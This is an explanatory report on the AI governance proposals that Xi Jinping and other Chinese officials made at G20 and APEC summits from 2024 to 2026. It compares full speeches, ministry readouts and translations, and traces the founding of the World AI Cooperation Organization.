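# Xi Jinping's AI governance proposals at G20 and APEC summits

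## What are these summits, and how do Xi's words on AI reach the public?

Xi Jinping, the president of China, has used the yearly summits of two international forums, the G20 and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), to say what China wants from international rules on artificial intelligence. China's leaders have asked that developing countries help write the rules and get help building their AI skills and infrastructure. Since 2025, they have also called for a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The relevant summits are the G20 in Rio de Janeiro and APEC in Lima in November 2024, APEC in Gyeongju and the G20 in Johannesburg in late 2025, and APEC in Shenzhen, hosted by China, in November 2026. Xi did not go to Johannesburg, so Premier Li Qiang, the head of China's government, spoke for China there.

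### The two forums

The G20 consists of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union. Finance ministers and central bankers started it in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, and national leaders have held G20 summits since 2008. Its members account for about 85 percent of world output and two-thirds of the world's people. According to *What Does the G20 Do?*, a backgrounder from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the group has no headquarters or staff. Members decide by consensus, and their agreements lack the force of international law, so a summit promise has an effect only where governments choose to act on it. Sometimes they do. For example, the backgrounder credits the G20 with the 2021 agreement on a global minimum corporate tax.

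APEC has 21 members around the Pacific. It calls them "economies" rather than countries because they include Hong Kong and Taiwan (under the name Chinese Taipei). It has a small secretariat in Singapore and central funding of about $5 million a year. But APEC's *How we work* describes cooperation as voluntary and decisions as non-binding, and members decide by consensus, with equal weight for every view.

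Nine countries, including China and the United States, belong to both forums. India, the European Union and all African countries are outside APEC. This matters for proposals addressed to developing countries, because APEC's developing economies are Asian, Pacific and Latin American, and no African government takes part in what APEC agrees.

Both forums rotate the chair among their members each year, and the chair has considerable influence over the discussion. The G20 presidency is responsible for setting the agenda in consultation with the other members. In APEC, senior officials prepare for the leaders' meeting over the year under the host's leadership. The host chooses the theme, runs the talks and can propose draft texts.

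The United States, which holds the G20 chair in 2026, has stretched these powers far. In July, The Star's *US hollows out G20 agenda* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Washington was presenting the December summit in Miami as a backdrop for a meeting between President Trump and Xi. By 30 October, the American invitation list left out South Africa, a founding member, and added Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called on the United States to invite South Africa, according to Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026).

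No host, though, can write the joint outcome alone, because under consensus one member's determined objection can keep a sentence out. A host can publish a statement in its own name, as the APEC chair did in 2019, but that isn't equivalent to a text that all the members have adopted. China could therefore put AI on the programme in Shenzhen, but it needed American consent for every word about AI in the joint text.

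### Speech, readout, news report, declaration

Most of what the public learns about Xi's part in a summit comes through China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its duties, according to *Main Responsibilities of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, include handling diplomacy between Chinese and foreign leaders, releasing information about important diplomatic activities and translating diplomatic documents. The other channel is Xinhua, the state news agency. Together they publish three distinct kinds of text about the same brief remarks.

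The longest version is the full text of the speech, which appears under Xi's name. A Beijing city government website printed the Rio address on global governance, *Working Together for a Fair and Equitable Global Governance System* (Xi, 2024), in Chinese and English together and credited Xinhua and the ministry. When a full text exists, it is the version to quote from.

The ministry also writes a readout, which is a government's own selective summary of what its leader said. Xinhua's reporters write news reports, which look like journalism and have bylines. On 20 November 2024, China's *Science and Technology Daily* ran one such report from Rio on its front page and directed readers to page 2 for the speech itself. The report was *习近平继续出席二十国集团领导人第十九次峰会* ("Xi Jinping continues to attend the 19th G20 leaders' summit"), by Yang Yijun and Chen Weihua (2024).

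A Xinhua report that agrees with a ministry readout does not independently confirm what Xi said. Xinhua's English account of the Rio session, *At G20 summit, Xi urges a fair, equitable global governance system* (2024), follows the ministry's readout almost sentence by sentence. The small differences look like the work of different editors. For example, the ministry has Xi calling for an end to the "war" in Gaza, while Xinhua uses "conflict".

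A leaders' declaration is the joint text that members adopt at the end of a summit, after their officials have negotiated it, so China does not write it alone. It is usually written in the first person plural. The Shenzhen Outlook of 19 November 2026, the text from APEC (2026) that closed China's year as host, opens "We, the Economic Leaders of APEC". A speech or readout is evidence of what China asked for, but only the declaration is evidence of what the other members would accept. A proposal can fill a paragraph of a speech or readout and be absent from the declaration.

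Chinese sources also differ in which of Xi's phrases they include. In Rio, Xi called for AI to be "for good and for all" and warned against letting it become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy". The warning appears in the Chinese full text and in the English version of the speech that Xinhua released, but not in the English readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Continues to Attend the 19th G20 Summit* (2024), or in Xinhua's English news report.

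Length explains at least part of this. The full text has four sentences on AI policy and the readout has two. The readout also omits other parts of the speech, including Xi's three principles for calming the war in Ukraine, and Xinhua dropped a demand for a review of World Bank shareholdings that the ministry had kept. The texts alone don't show whether an editor cut the line about the rich to save space or to soften the tone. A point's absence from a readout doesn't necessarily mean that China has given it up.

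Governments in China and elsewhere also write these summaries with home audiences in mind. China-US Focus' *Tale of Two Readouts* (2024) compared the Chinese and American accounts of a phone call between Xi and President Biden in April 2024. The two accounts read like records of different conversations, though the magazine judged that neither side was lying. Each side had kept the parts that made its own leader look firm and diplomatic.

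The English versions go through one more step, official translation. A department of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs produces English, French, Spanish and Portuguese texts for important diplomatic events. The credit line on the Gyeongju speech, *共同开创可持续的美好明天* ("Jointly creating a sustainable and better tomorrow") (Xi, 2025), lists Xinhua as the source and the ministry as the provider of the English. Foreign readers can take the official English as wording China stands behind, but it isn't guaranteed to match the Chinese closely.

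In *Translators and traitors*, an analysis for the Australia-China Relations Institute in Sydney, Bell (2022) found that the ministry's translations vary in quality. They are often based on edited paraphrases of what a leader said, and they sometimes differ from the Chinese because they are written for different readers. China Focus' *What's Lost in Translation?* adds that scholars outside China rely heavily on these statements as primary sources but rarely ask whether the two versions agree.

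The translation of just four characters can change how a diplomatic remark is understood, as a well-known dispute shows. In January 2025 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, 希望你好自为之. The ministry translated this as "I hope you will act accordingly", but the Associated Press took it as a veiled warning to Rubio to behave himself. *Diplo speak*, a post by VHM on the blog Language Log, discusses the AP report.

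The AI passages also differ between Chinese and English, though less sharply. The Chinese text of the Rio speech puts the "game" of rich countries and rich people in quotation marks, as if Xi were borrowing an existing expression. The English drops the marks, making it a plain statement. The English "for all" is also vaguer than the Chinese 造福全人类 ("bring benefit to all humanity"). An English reader could take "AI for all" as a promise that everyone will have access to the technology, whereas the Chinese refers to benefit, which is easier to claim and harder to measure. Checking the Chinese is therefore important for any argument that depends on a single phrase.

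### What China had already proposed

Two terms recur in the Chinese proposals. Capacity-building is help with skills, infrastructure, data and institutions so that a country can develop, use and govern AI itself. An example could be a research laboratory that a richer and a poorer country run together. The AI divide is the gap between countries that have AI technology and skills and those that lack them. A rural clinic without reliable internet, for instance, cannot use an online diagnostic tool, however cheap it becomes. In his Gyeongju speech, Xi called this divide 智能鸿沟, literally an "intelligence gap", and paired it with the older digital divide.

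When Xi spoke in Rio in November 2024, China could already cite three texts on AI governance. He had announced the earliest on 18 October 2023 in Beijing, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure and investment abroad. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported the announcement the same day in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). China's Permanent Representative to the UN then sent the text to the Secretary-General with a *Letter dated 23 October 2023*.

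China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. It calls for assisting developing countries and giving them more say in global AI governance. It also says that AI should always remain under human control and that testing should depend on the level of risk. The initiative emphasizes sovereignty, saying that suppliers of AI products must obey the laws of the countries they sell to and that nobody should use AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs.

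The Initiative opposes "forming exclusive groups" to keep others from developing AI, and disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". It names no country, but the United States had by then restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and the passage reads like a complaint about those controls. The closing lines support discussions within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. China proposed an organization of its own nearly two years later.

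China then took the development half of this programme to the UN General Assembly, which adopted resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), without a vote on 1 July 2024. China proposed the resolution and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). Introducing the draft, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that most people, especially in developing countries, had not yet had real access to AI or benefited from it, according to China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024).

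The resolution attributes the AI divide largely to a lack of connectivity and skills. It encourages states, especially richer ones, to offer training courses, technical assistance, joint laboratories and AI capacity-building centres. It covers only civilian uses. The resolution uses the verbs "encourages" and "calls upon", says technology should be transferred "on mutually agreed terms", and commits no government to a fixed sum or a deadline.

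The resolution is noticeably milder than the Initiative. The Initiative calls for AI technologies to be open to the public on open-source terms, whereas the resolution notes both the benefits and the potential risks of open-source software and models. It replaces the Initiative's complaint about coercive measures with a narrower concern about actions that break international law. It repeatedly mentions human rights, a phrase the Initiative never uses, and drops the proposal for a new institution to govern AI. It keeps equal opportunities for all states, a "non-discriminatory business environment" and the central idea that countries with AI capacity should help those without it, which was evidently the part of China's programme that nearly everyone could agree on.

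Three days later, organizers of the World AI Conference in Shanghai issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. Li Qiang attended the conference's opening on 4 July 2024, according to gov.cn (2024), the Chinese government's website. The declaration (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) has five headings, covering development, safety, governance, public participation and social well-being. It calls for a global governance mechanism with the United Nations as the "main channel", a stronger voice for developing countries and "fair distribution of AI infrastructure".

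The declaration covers safety in more detail than a summit speech can. It calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, with humans making and supervising decisions, and it leaves each country to write its own rules in light of its national conditions. Nearly every paragraph begins with "we", as in a declaration by governments, but the published text has no list of signatories, so it is better evidence of China's position than of any agreement between states. In Rio, Xi cited the declaration and the UN resolution one after the other, although the General Assembly had adopted only the resolution.

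## What did China say about AI at the G20 in Rio and Johannesburg?

Xi gave two speeches at the Rio de Janeiro summit on 18 November 2024, and only the second mentions AI. The leaders' first session was on hunger and poverty, and their second was on reforming the institutions of global governance. Xi's second speech made five points, on the economy, finance, trade, digital governance and the environment, and he mentioned AI under digital governance.

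### What Xi asked for in Rio

In his fourth point, Xi first asked the G20 to strengthen its Digital Economy Ministers' Meeting, which brings together the members' ministers for digital policy, and to let it lead in writing rules for "emerging areas". AI is the obvious candidate for such an area, though he did not name it until the next sentence. Two months earlier, in the Brazilian city of Maceió, the ministers had discussed "artificial intelligence for inclusive sustainable development and inequalities reduction", according to their joint declaration, G20 (2024). They had treated AI as a question of inequality, much as Xi did.

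He then called for more international governance and cooperation on AI. He warned against AI becoming "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy," but didn't say which rules he wanted or what rich countries should do differently. He ended with his only specific request, inviting G20 members to the World AI Conference that China would hold in 2025.

The first speech, *Building a Just World of Common Development* (Xi, 2024), lists eight Chinese actions for global development. The fifth, an Initiative on International Cooperation in Open Science, is relevant to AI but does not mention it. Open science means making research papers, data and methods freely available. The initiative's stated aim is to give the Global South, roughly the developing countries, better access to advances in science, technology and innovation. China proposed it with Brazil, South Africa and the African Union. Brazil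 held the G20 chair at the time, and South Africa was about to take it over.

In the speech, Xi gave no budget or date for open science and did not list what would be shared. He gave large figures for other actions on the list: 700 billion yuan in added financing for the Belt and Road, 360 billion yuan in financial support for Africa, and $20 billion in development funds for uses including the digital economy.

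In the same speech, Xi asked for more "bridges of cooperation" and less "small yard, high fences". Biden administration officials had used nearly the same phrase as the latter for their policy of guarding a few sensitive technologies with strict export controls. Xi did not name the United States or advanced chips, but his complaint resembles the one about "exclusive groups" in China's 2023 initiative on AI governance. He also asked for support for developing countries in "digital, smart and green development", the closest he came to mentioning AI in this first speech.

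### The full text beside the readout

The English readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs shortens the fourth point from six sentences to four. The table follows the order of the speech.

| Full text of the speech | English readout |
|---|---|
| Improve global digital governance and build an innovative world economy | Kept |
| Strengthen the G20 Digital Economy Ministers' Meeting and let it lead on the digital transition and on rules for emerging areas | Keeps the tasks, drops the ministers' meeting |
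| Step up international governance and cooperation on AI, so that it is "for good and for all" | Kept, with "strengthened" for "step up" |
| AI should not be a game of the rich countries and the wealthy | Dropped |
| China hosted the 2024 World AI Conference and issued the Shanghai Declaration | Dropped |
| China, with others, promoted the UN resolution on AI capacity-building | Dropped |
| China will hold another conference in 2025 and welcomes G20 members | Kept word for word |

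In the speech, Xi names the ministers' meeting as the body that should lead. The readout omits the meeting and says only that it is "important to lead", without specifying who should do so. This omission matters because someone who read only the readout would not learn that China had asked for any change in how the G20 handles digital rules. They would find an appeal for AI to benefit everyone, which hardly any government would dispute, and an invitation to a conference.

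The ministry made similar cuts elsewhere. It left out Xi's call for creditors to join in debt relief for developing countries, the name of a supply-chain initiative that China had launched with Indonesia, and the "friends for peace" group on Ukraine that it had formed with Brazil. It also shortened his opposition to "unilateralism and protectionism" to protectionism alone. One cut changes his meaning. Xi wanted a stronger financial safety net and, separately, faster work on a G20 sustainable finance plan to meet developing countries' need for green funding. In the readout, the safety net is supposed to meet that need.

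The readout omitted references to particular documents and groups from several parts of the speech, not just the part on AI, although it kept the Paris Agreement on climate change. It is therefore a fair guide to the general tone of China's position on AI but a poor guide to what China requested in Rio.

### What the Rio declaration took up

The leaders' declaration addresses some of the same topics in different terms. According to *Adopted G20 Rio de Janeiro Leaders’ Declaration*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation, the leaders backed a "pro-innovation" approach to regulating AI that upholds human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, safety, privacy and data protection. They called for international cooperation, through the UN and other forums, that includes the views of both developed and developing countries. They also addressed workers' concerns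 and welcomed labour ministers' decision to set guidelines for safe and trustworthy AI in the workplace.

The G20 leaders' call to include developing countries is the clearest overlap with what Xi wanted. The match is looser on the UN, which the Shanghai Declaration had called the "main channel" for governing AI but the G20 leaders put alongside other forums. They also praised the G20's working group on the digital economy, which is consistent with Xi's request about the digital ministers, but they did not give those ministers a stronger mandate. Xi's four sentences on AI do not mention human rights, privacy or workers.

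Xi's speech does not explain its overlap with the declaration. The summit lasted two days (G20, 2024), and the leaders issued the declaration on the first, the day Xi spoke. Officials had negotiated the wording beforehand under Brazil's presidency, which had made inequality central to its programme, so China was promoting a goal the host already supported.

### Li Qiang in Johannesburg

Xi did not attend the next summit, in Johannesburg on 22 and 23 November 2025. Premier Li Qiang represented China and spoke in all three sessions. His opening remarks were about free trade, solidarity and reform of the international financial institutions, according to *Li Qiang Attends the First Session of the 20th G20 Summit* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He did not mention AI in those remarks or in the second session, where he spoke about the environment, energy and food.

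Li raised AI in the third session, on "A Fair and a Just Future for All", as the first of three points. He warned that new technology could create new inequalities and development gaps. He said the G20 should promote joint research and the sharing of results, bridge the AI divide and improve the rules for governing AI. He then welcomed more countries to join an action plan on open science and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed that summer. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published this account in *Li Qiang Attends the Second and Third Sessions of the 20th G20* (2025).

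Li's proposal in Johannesburg was more concrete than Xi's in Rio. Xi had invited the G20 to a conference in 2024, while a year later Li invited countries to join an organization, although China had not yet set it up. The open-science initiative had also become an action plan, and Li presented it together with AI, which Xi had not done.

Li also called on the G20 to step up capacity-building assistance "in Africa and other developing countries". This came under his third point, with jobs, women and young people, and did not mention AI. Such assistance could include AI training, but Li did not promise any. The readout's call for a prudent approach to "potential military and other applications" comes under the second point, on critical minerals, and is not about military AI.

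The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit, which adopted a leaders' declaration without it. The declaration therefore doesn't show how much of China's programme Washington would accept, which matters because the United States is home to many of the leading AI companies and controls exports of the chips that China wants.

### AI at the G20 under the American presidency

In September 2026, the United States held the G20 chair and invited ministers to Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to discuss innovation. A White House official said beforehand that Washington would ask members not to build new institutions for governing AI (Reuters, cited in Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). Xi had announced the creation of such an institution in July.

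China sent Jiang Chenghua, a vice minister of commerce, to the G20 innovation ministers' meeting in North Carolina. He repeated Xi's call for countries to coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards and to agree soon on a global framework with broad support. He described open-source AI as an effective way to narrow the divide between countries and said the UN should be the main channel for setting AI standards. *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026) ("G20 innovation ministers' meeting held in North Carolina"), by the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, reports his remarks and his meetings with the heads of the American, Brazilian, Italian and Russian delegations.

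The ministers agreed on a text. The host's account, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling it "a historic moment of unity". IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) also reported a consensus that overcame political differences. The statement itself, G20 (2026), is worded a little more carefully and speaks for the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill".

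Its central sentence on governance asks members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty", while leaving room for international discussions. This is very different from the global framework that Jiang had described. China could still sign it fairly comfortably, because its own 2023 initiative also insists on sovereignty. But China uses that principle to argue against interference by other states, whereas the United States uses it to argue against international oversight.

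Most of the rest sounds American. Ministers affirmed that consumers will decide through "free market competition" which AI models suit them best. They listed market barriers to address, including involuntary technology transfer requirements, an old American complaint about China. In a companion document, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), they committed to applying existing rules to new technologies where they can, writing new rules only to fill gaps, and weighing the disadvantages of adopting a technology late.

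The two documents mention developing countries mostly in connection with voluntary help. The principles promote capacity-building, shared knowledge and technology partnerships, taking account of countries' different stages of development. The ministers' statement supports helping developing countries run intellectual property systems, and it uses the word "voluntary" three times in one sentence on AI skills. Neither document mentions the AI divide, open-source AI, the UN or the World AI Cooperation Organization.

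But Washington did not get everything it wanted in writing either, since neither document contains a sentence against new international bodies. A government that has signed both can still join China's. Judging by Chapel Hill, when the United States takes part, the G20 will accept capacity-building as something members may choose to offer, but will leave China's institutional proposals out of the text.

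The leaders' summit is due on 14 and 15 December 2026 at the Trump National Doral, a resort near Miami that belongs to the president's family. Yicai described the Chapel Hill statement as preparation for it. AI is very likely to come up. *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) reports that local experts expect it to be a major topic. *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), which Global Governance Media produced with the G20 Research Group in Toronto, is not an official agenda, but one of the three themes on its cover is innovation, including support for "super intelligence".

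Xi himself may represent China this time. President Trump said in early December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) ("Xi Jinping will take part in the G20 in Florida"). As of 5 December, Trump was the only source for this. Two days earlier, a Bloomberg reporter had asked Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, about a possible meeting of the Chinese, American and Russian leaders in the United States, and she had no information, ifeng.com (2026) reported. A three-way meeting looks unlikely because Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov is to lead the Russian delegation, according to Xinhua's *Russian FM to lead Moscow's delegation at G20 Miami summit* (2026).

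If Xi repeats his Rio message on AI at the G20 summit in Miami, fewer of its natural supporters will be there. The UN, China's preferred channel for AI rules, had received no invitation by 3 December, according to a spokesperson for the secretary-general cited by Xinhua. South Africa, a partner in the open-science initiative, will also be absent, Menéndez reports in *G20 en Doral*.

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and plans to make global standards for regulating AI the theme of its November summit in Manchester. Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026) ("Media: 2027 G20 summit theme will be setting global AI standards"), a Russian state agency's summary of a report in The Economist, attributes the plan to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Britain hopes to mediate between the United States and China, drawing on research by its AI Security Institute. Burnham conceded that controls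 acceptable to both countries would not be easy to design.

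## What did Xi propose on AI at APEC before China's turn as host?

At the APEC summit in Lima in November 2024, Xi treated AI mainly as a source of economic growth. A year later, in Gyeongju, South Korea, he promoted a new international organization for AI, which China and 28 other countries agreed to establish in July 2026.

### Lima, November 2024

In *Keeping Abreast of the Trend of the Times and Jointly Promoting Prosperity*, a written speech to business leaders in Lima dated 15 November, Xi (2024) called for using AI and other emerging technologies to "rev up the world economy". He also wanted to help developing countries build capacity in science and technology and to give the Global South a stronger voice in economic governance, but he did not tie either request to AI in particular.

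In his speech to the other leaders the next day, *Shouldering Responsibility to Our Times And Jointly Promoting Asia-Pacific Development*, Xi (2024) listed AI, quantum information, and life and health as fields in which APEC's members should cooperate more. This was part of a point about green innovation. He asked for an "open, fair, just and nondiscriminatory ecosystem for innovation" and for members to tear down walls that impede the flow of technology, presumably including American export controls on chips.

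Xi said China would launch a Global Cross-Border Data Flow Cooperation Initiative to make moving data between countries easier and safer. Companies often train and run AI systems on data from several countries, whose governments have different rules on what may leave. Xi also said China had proposed "exchanges and dialogue on approaches to AI" within APEC. Governments could use such a dialogue to compare their policies without having to change them.

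Xi did not mention the risks of AI, the AI divide or international AI rules in either Lima speech. Two days later, in Rio, he called for more international governance of AI and warned against letting it become a game of the rich. The settings probably explain much of the difference, since APEC is mainly about trade and growth, while the Rio session was about reforming global institutions.

Xi has also discussed AI with American presidents around APEC summits. His discussions of AI with President Biden were mostly about its dangers. When the two met near San Francisco in November 2023, they agreed to hold government talks on AI. According to the White House readout, the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI and improve safety, whereas the Chinese readout mentioned only a dialogue between governments. In Lima a year later, both governments reported that the leaders had agreed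 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi met President Trump in Busan on 30 October 2025, just before the Gyeongju summit. China's readout listed AI among possible areas of cooperation, along with telecom fraud and infectious diseases. The White House fact sheet on their deal covered trade and did not mention cooperation on AI.

### The Gyeongju speech

Trump flew home after that meeting and missed the APEC leaders' summit, Dawn (2025) reported. On 1 November, Xi gave the other leaders a speech with three points, on digital technology, green development and inclusive growth. Most of his remarks on AI came under digital technology.

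In *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future*, Xi (2025) said AI should benefit the people of all countries and regions, and that its development should be "beneficial, safe and fair". He didn't define these terms. The Chinese word for "safe", 安全, also means "secure", so it can cover attacks and threats to the state as well as accidents. Xi was more specific in Shanghai in July 2026, when he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Oman Observer's *AI development can't be a solo performance by a single country* reproduces much of the Shanghai speech.

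In Gyeongju he also asked members to deepen cooperation on open-source technologies. Developers of open-source software publish it for others to use and change, and several Chinese companies release their AI models in a similar way, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. The request fit Xi's development message, because using these models can be much cheaper for a poorer country than building its own or paying an American company for access. It would also serve China's industry by helping Chinese developers gain users abroad.

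Xi offered to work with all APEC members to raise AI literacy and bridge the digital and AI divides. His Chinese text refers to the AI literacy of 民众 (ordinary people), a word the official English omits. He also promised to promote APEC initiatives on AI in health care and on digital skills for women. He gave no funding amount or number of training places for any of this. The only fund he mentioned was one China had financed within APEC to use digital technology for the green transition. He urged developed economies to keep giving developing ones money, technology and help with capacity-building, but he did so in the passage on climate.

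The most ambitious item was the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi wanted it to work through cooperation in three areas:

- **Development strategies** are governments' plans for building computing centres, training people and using AI in the economy. Two neighbouring countries could, for example, agree to share a computing centre that neither could afford alone.
- **Governance rules** set out what developers and users of AI must do, such as labelling AI-generated images. If countries align their rules, a company can sell the same product in all of them.
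- **Technical standards** are detailed specifications, for instance for testing a model's accuracy or exchanging data between two systems. They have commercial weight, because a company whose products already meet a standard has nothing to redesign.

Xi gave no examples, so these are only illustrations. He spoke of cooperation on rules, which is a weaker claim than Dawn's, that the organization "could set governance rules". Xinhua's *Xi urges Asia-Pacific economies to jointly forge a sustainable, brighter future* (2025) left out all three areas, including the work on rules and standards that most worries the organization's critics.

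### Did Xi call AI a public good?

In the official English text of the speech, Xi said the organization would provide "public goods on AI", and Xinhua's English report uses the same phrase. Dawn instead reported him as saying that the organization could make AI a "public good for the international community". TechInformed, a technology news site, also reported that he called for AI to be treated as a public good, and attributed this to Xinhua.

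Economists call something a public good if everyone can use it and one person's use leaves no less for others, as with a published weather forecast. If AI itself were a public good, keeping the best models private would be hard to justify, in China or anywhere else. "Public goods on AI" could be much more modest, such as training courses or shared standards. The Chinese phrase, 人工智能公共产品, puts "AI" directly before "public goods" with no preposition, which may be how the confusion arose.

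Xi's later remarks support the modest reading. In July 2026 he said China was committed to providing "international public goods relating to AI", then listed Chinese initiatives and plans, the UN resolution on capacity-building, and the organization itself. *Riding the wave of innovation* (Xiong, 2026), a Xinhua article, also describes the organization as a public good. China's leaders appear to use the term for almost any service a country offers to others, including a document.

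The press version had some precedent in Chinese policy. In July 2025, the World AI Conference in Shanghai issued a plan for global AI governance. One English translation, Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), includes the statement that AI "can also be an international public good". This wording describes what AI might become, and Xi did not repeat it in Gyeongju.

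### What the leaders adopted in Gyeongju

The Gyeongju Declaration endorsed the APEC AI Initiative (2026–2030), a programme of cooperation to support AI capacity in the region, TechInformed reported. South Korea, the host, had proposed the initiative.

The AI initiative has three broad aims: economic growth through AI innovation, capacity-building so that more people share the benefits, and private investment in AI infrastructure. Capacity-building is closest to what Xi had asked for. The emphasis on innovation and private investment seems closer to American preferences, and it also suited South Korea, which has large technology companies. China and the United States both accepted the text.

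Neither the declaration nor the initiative mentions the World AI Cooperation Organization. The United States, which rejects regulation of AI by international bodies, would have had to agree to any reference to it. China went ahead with the organization outside APEC.

### From proposal to organization

Li Qiang had first proposed the organization at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Preparations took another year, although some reports, including Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, treated it as if it already existed. In June 2026 China was still stepping up preparations and inviting countries to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

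Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi signing for China. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the aim as the healthy and orderly development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", a phrase Xi had used in Gyeongju. The next day Xi announced that the organization had been established.

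Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By mid-August the total was 38, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists the first 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Sixteen are in Asia (where SESEC counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Only six belong to APEC: China, Russia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam and Brunei. Five are G20 countries: China, Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa. The organization therefore gives China a forum on AI with many African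 members, which APEC cannot provide, but most of the governments Xi addressed in Gyeongju had not joined.

China has continued to recruit. At a meeting with the Mekong countries on 4 November 2026, Wang Yi said that more of them would be welcome, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 5, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam had already signed, which left Thailand, an APEC member whose foreign minister co-chaired the meeting.

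Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has gone through the agreement article by article. The organization deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include:

- matching supply and demand for AI among member states
- cooperating on capacity-building
- coordinating strategies, rules and standards, the three areas in Xi's speech
- encouraging an open-source ecosystem
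- promoting convergence with the UN's work on AI.

These functions are worded in terms of coordination and best practice, and none would let the organization inspect AI companies or penalise a government. Magliveras thinks, however, that the organization could eventually produce binding principles.

A Council of member states makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council first seeks consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, whereas APEC and the G20 require consensus. Two-thirds of all members must attend, which is at least 26 of the 38. If only 26 attended and all of them voted, 18 could carry a decision.

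Members will pay annual contributions based on the classes that the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, uses to divide its costs. The Council can also consider each member's level of development and ability to pay. It may accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if this does not distort the organization's purposes, and the organization can earn revenue from cooperative projects. The Council has yet to work out the financial details, and Magliveras reports no figures for the budget or China's share.

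The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it, so in legal terms Xi's announcement in July was early. On 9 November, ten days before the Shenzhen summit closed, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was "taking the lead" in ratifying and would keep working to get the organization running (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*, 2026). He also counted all 38 countries as founding members, a term the ministry had used in July for the 29 that signed at the ceremony.

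Magliveras worries about what happens if few others follow. He writes that with three members, two could meet and one vote could carry a decision. That seems slightly off, because a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both, unless one member abstains. But he is right that an organization with three members would hardly be a world organization.

### Would it compete with the UN?

The UN already has two new AI bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. China has long said the UN should be the main channel for AI rules, so it needs to explain why it is building another institution in Shanghai.

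Its answer is that the organization will support the UN. Convergence with the UN process is one of the organization's functions under the founding agreement, and SESEC lists helping the UN play a better role among the work priorities. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. He called the organization a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The remark was friendly but doesn't commit the UN's members to anything.

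Magliveras is less concerned about duplication than about the UN losing its place. In his view, the UN's initiatives cannot lead to binding law on AI, and no treaty is under discussion. He questions how the UN could leave the new organization's rules out of its own deliberations if those rules were usable. If he is right, China could formally respect the UN's role and still shape what the UN eventually adopts. That depends on the organization producing rules that its members can agree on, and it has not yet produced any.

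### Would it serve Chinese influence and exports?

In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Basu (2026) argues that China's AI diplomacy used to concentrate on infrastructure and related technical standards, but now also aims to reshape global norms and institutions. SESEC compares the organization to the Belt and Road. Because most of the organization's members have limited technology of their own, SESEC asks whether they will contribute to common standards or simply adopt Chinese ones.

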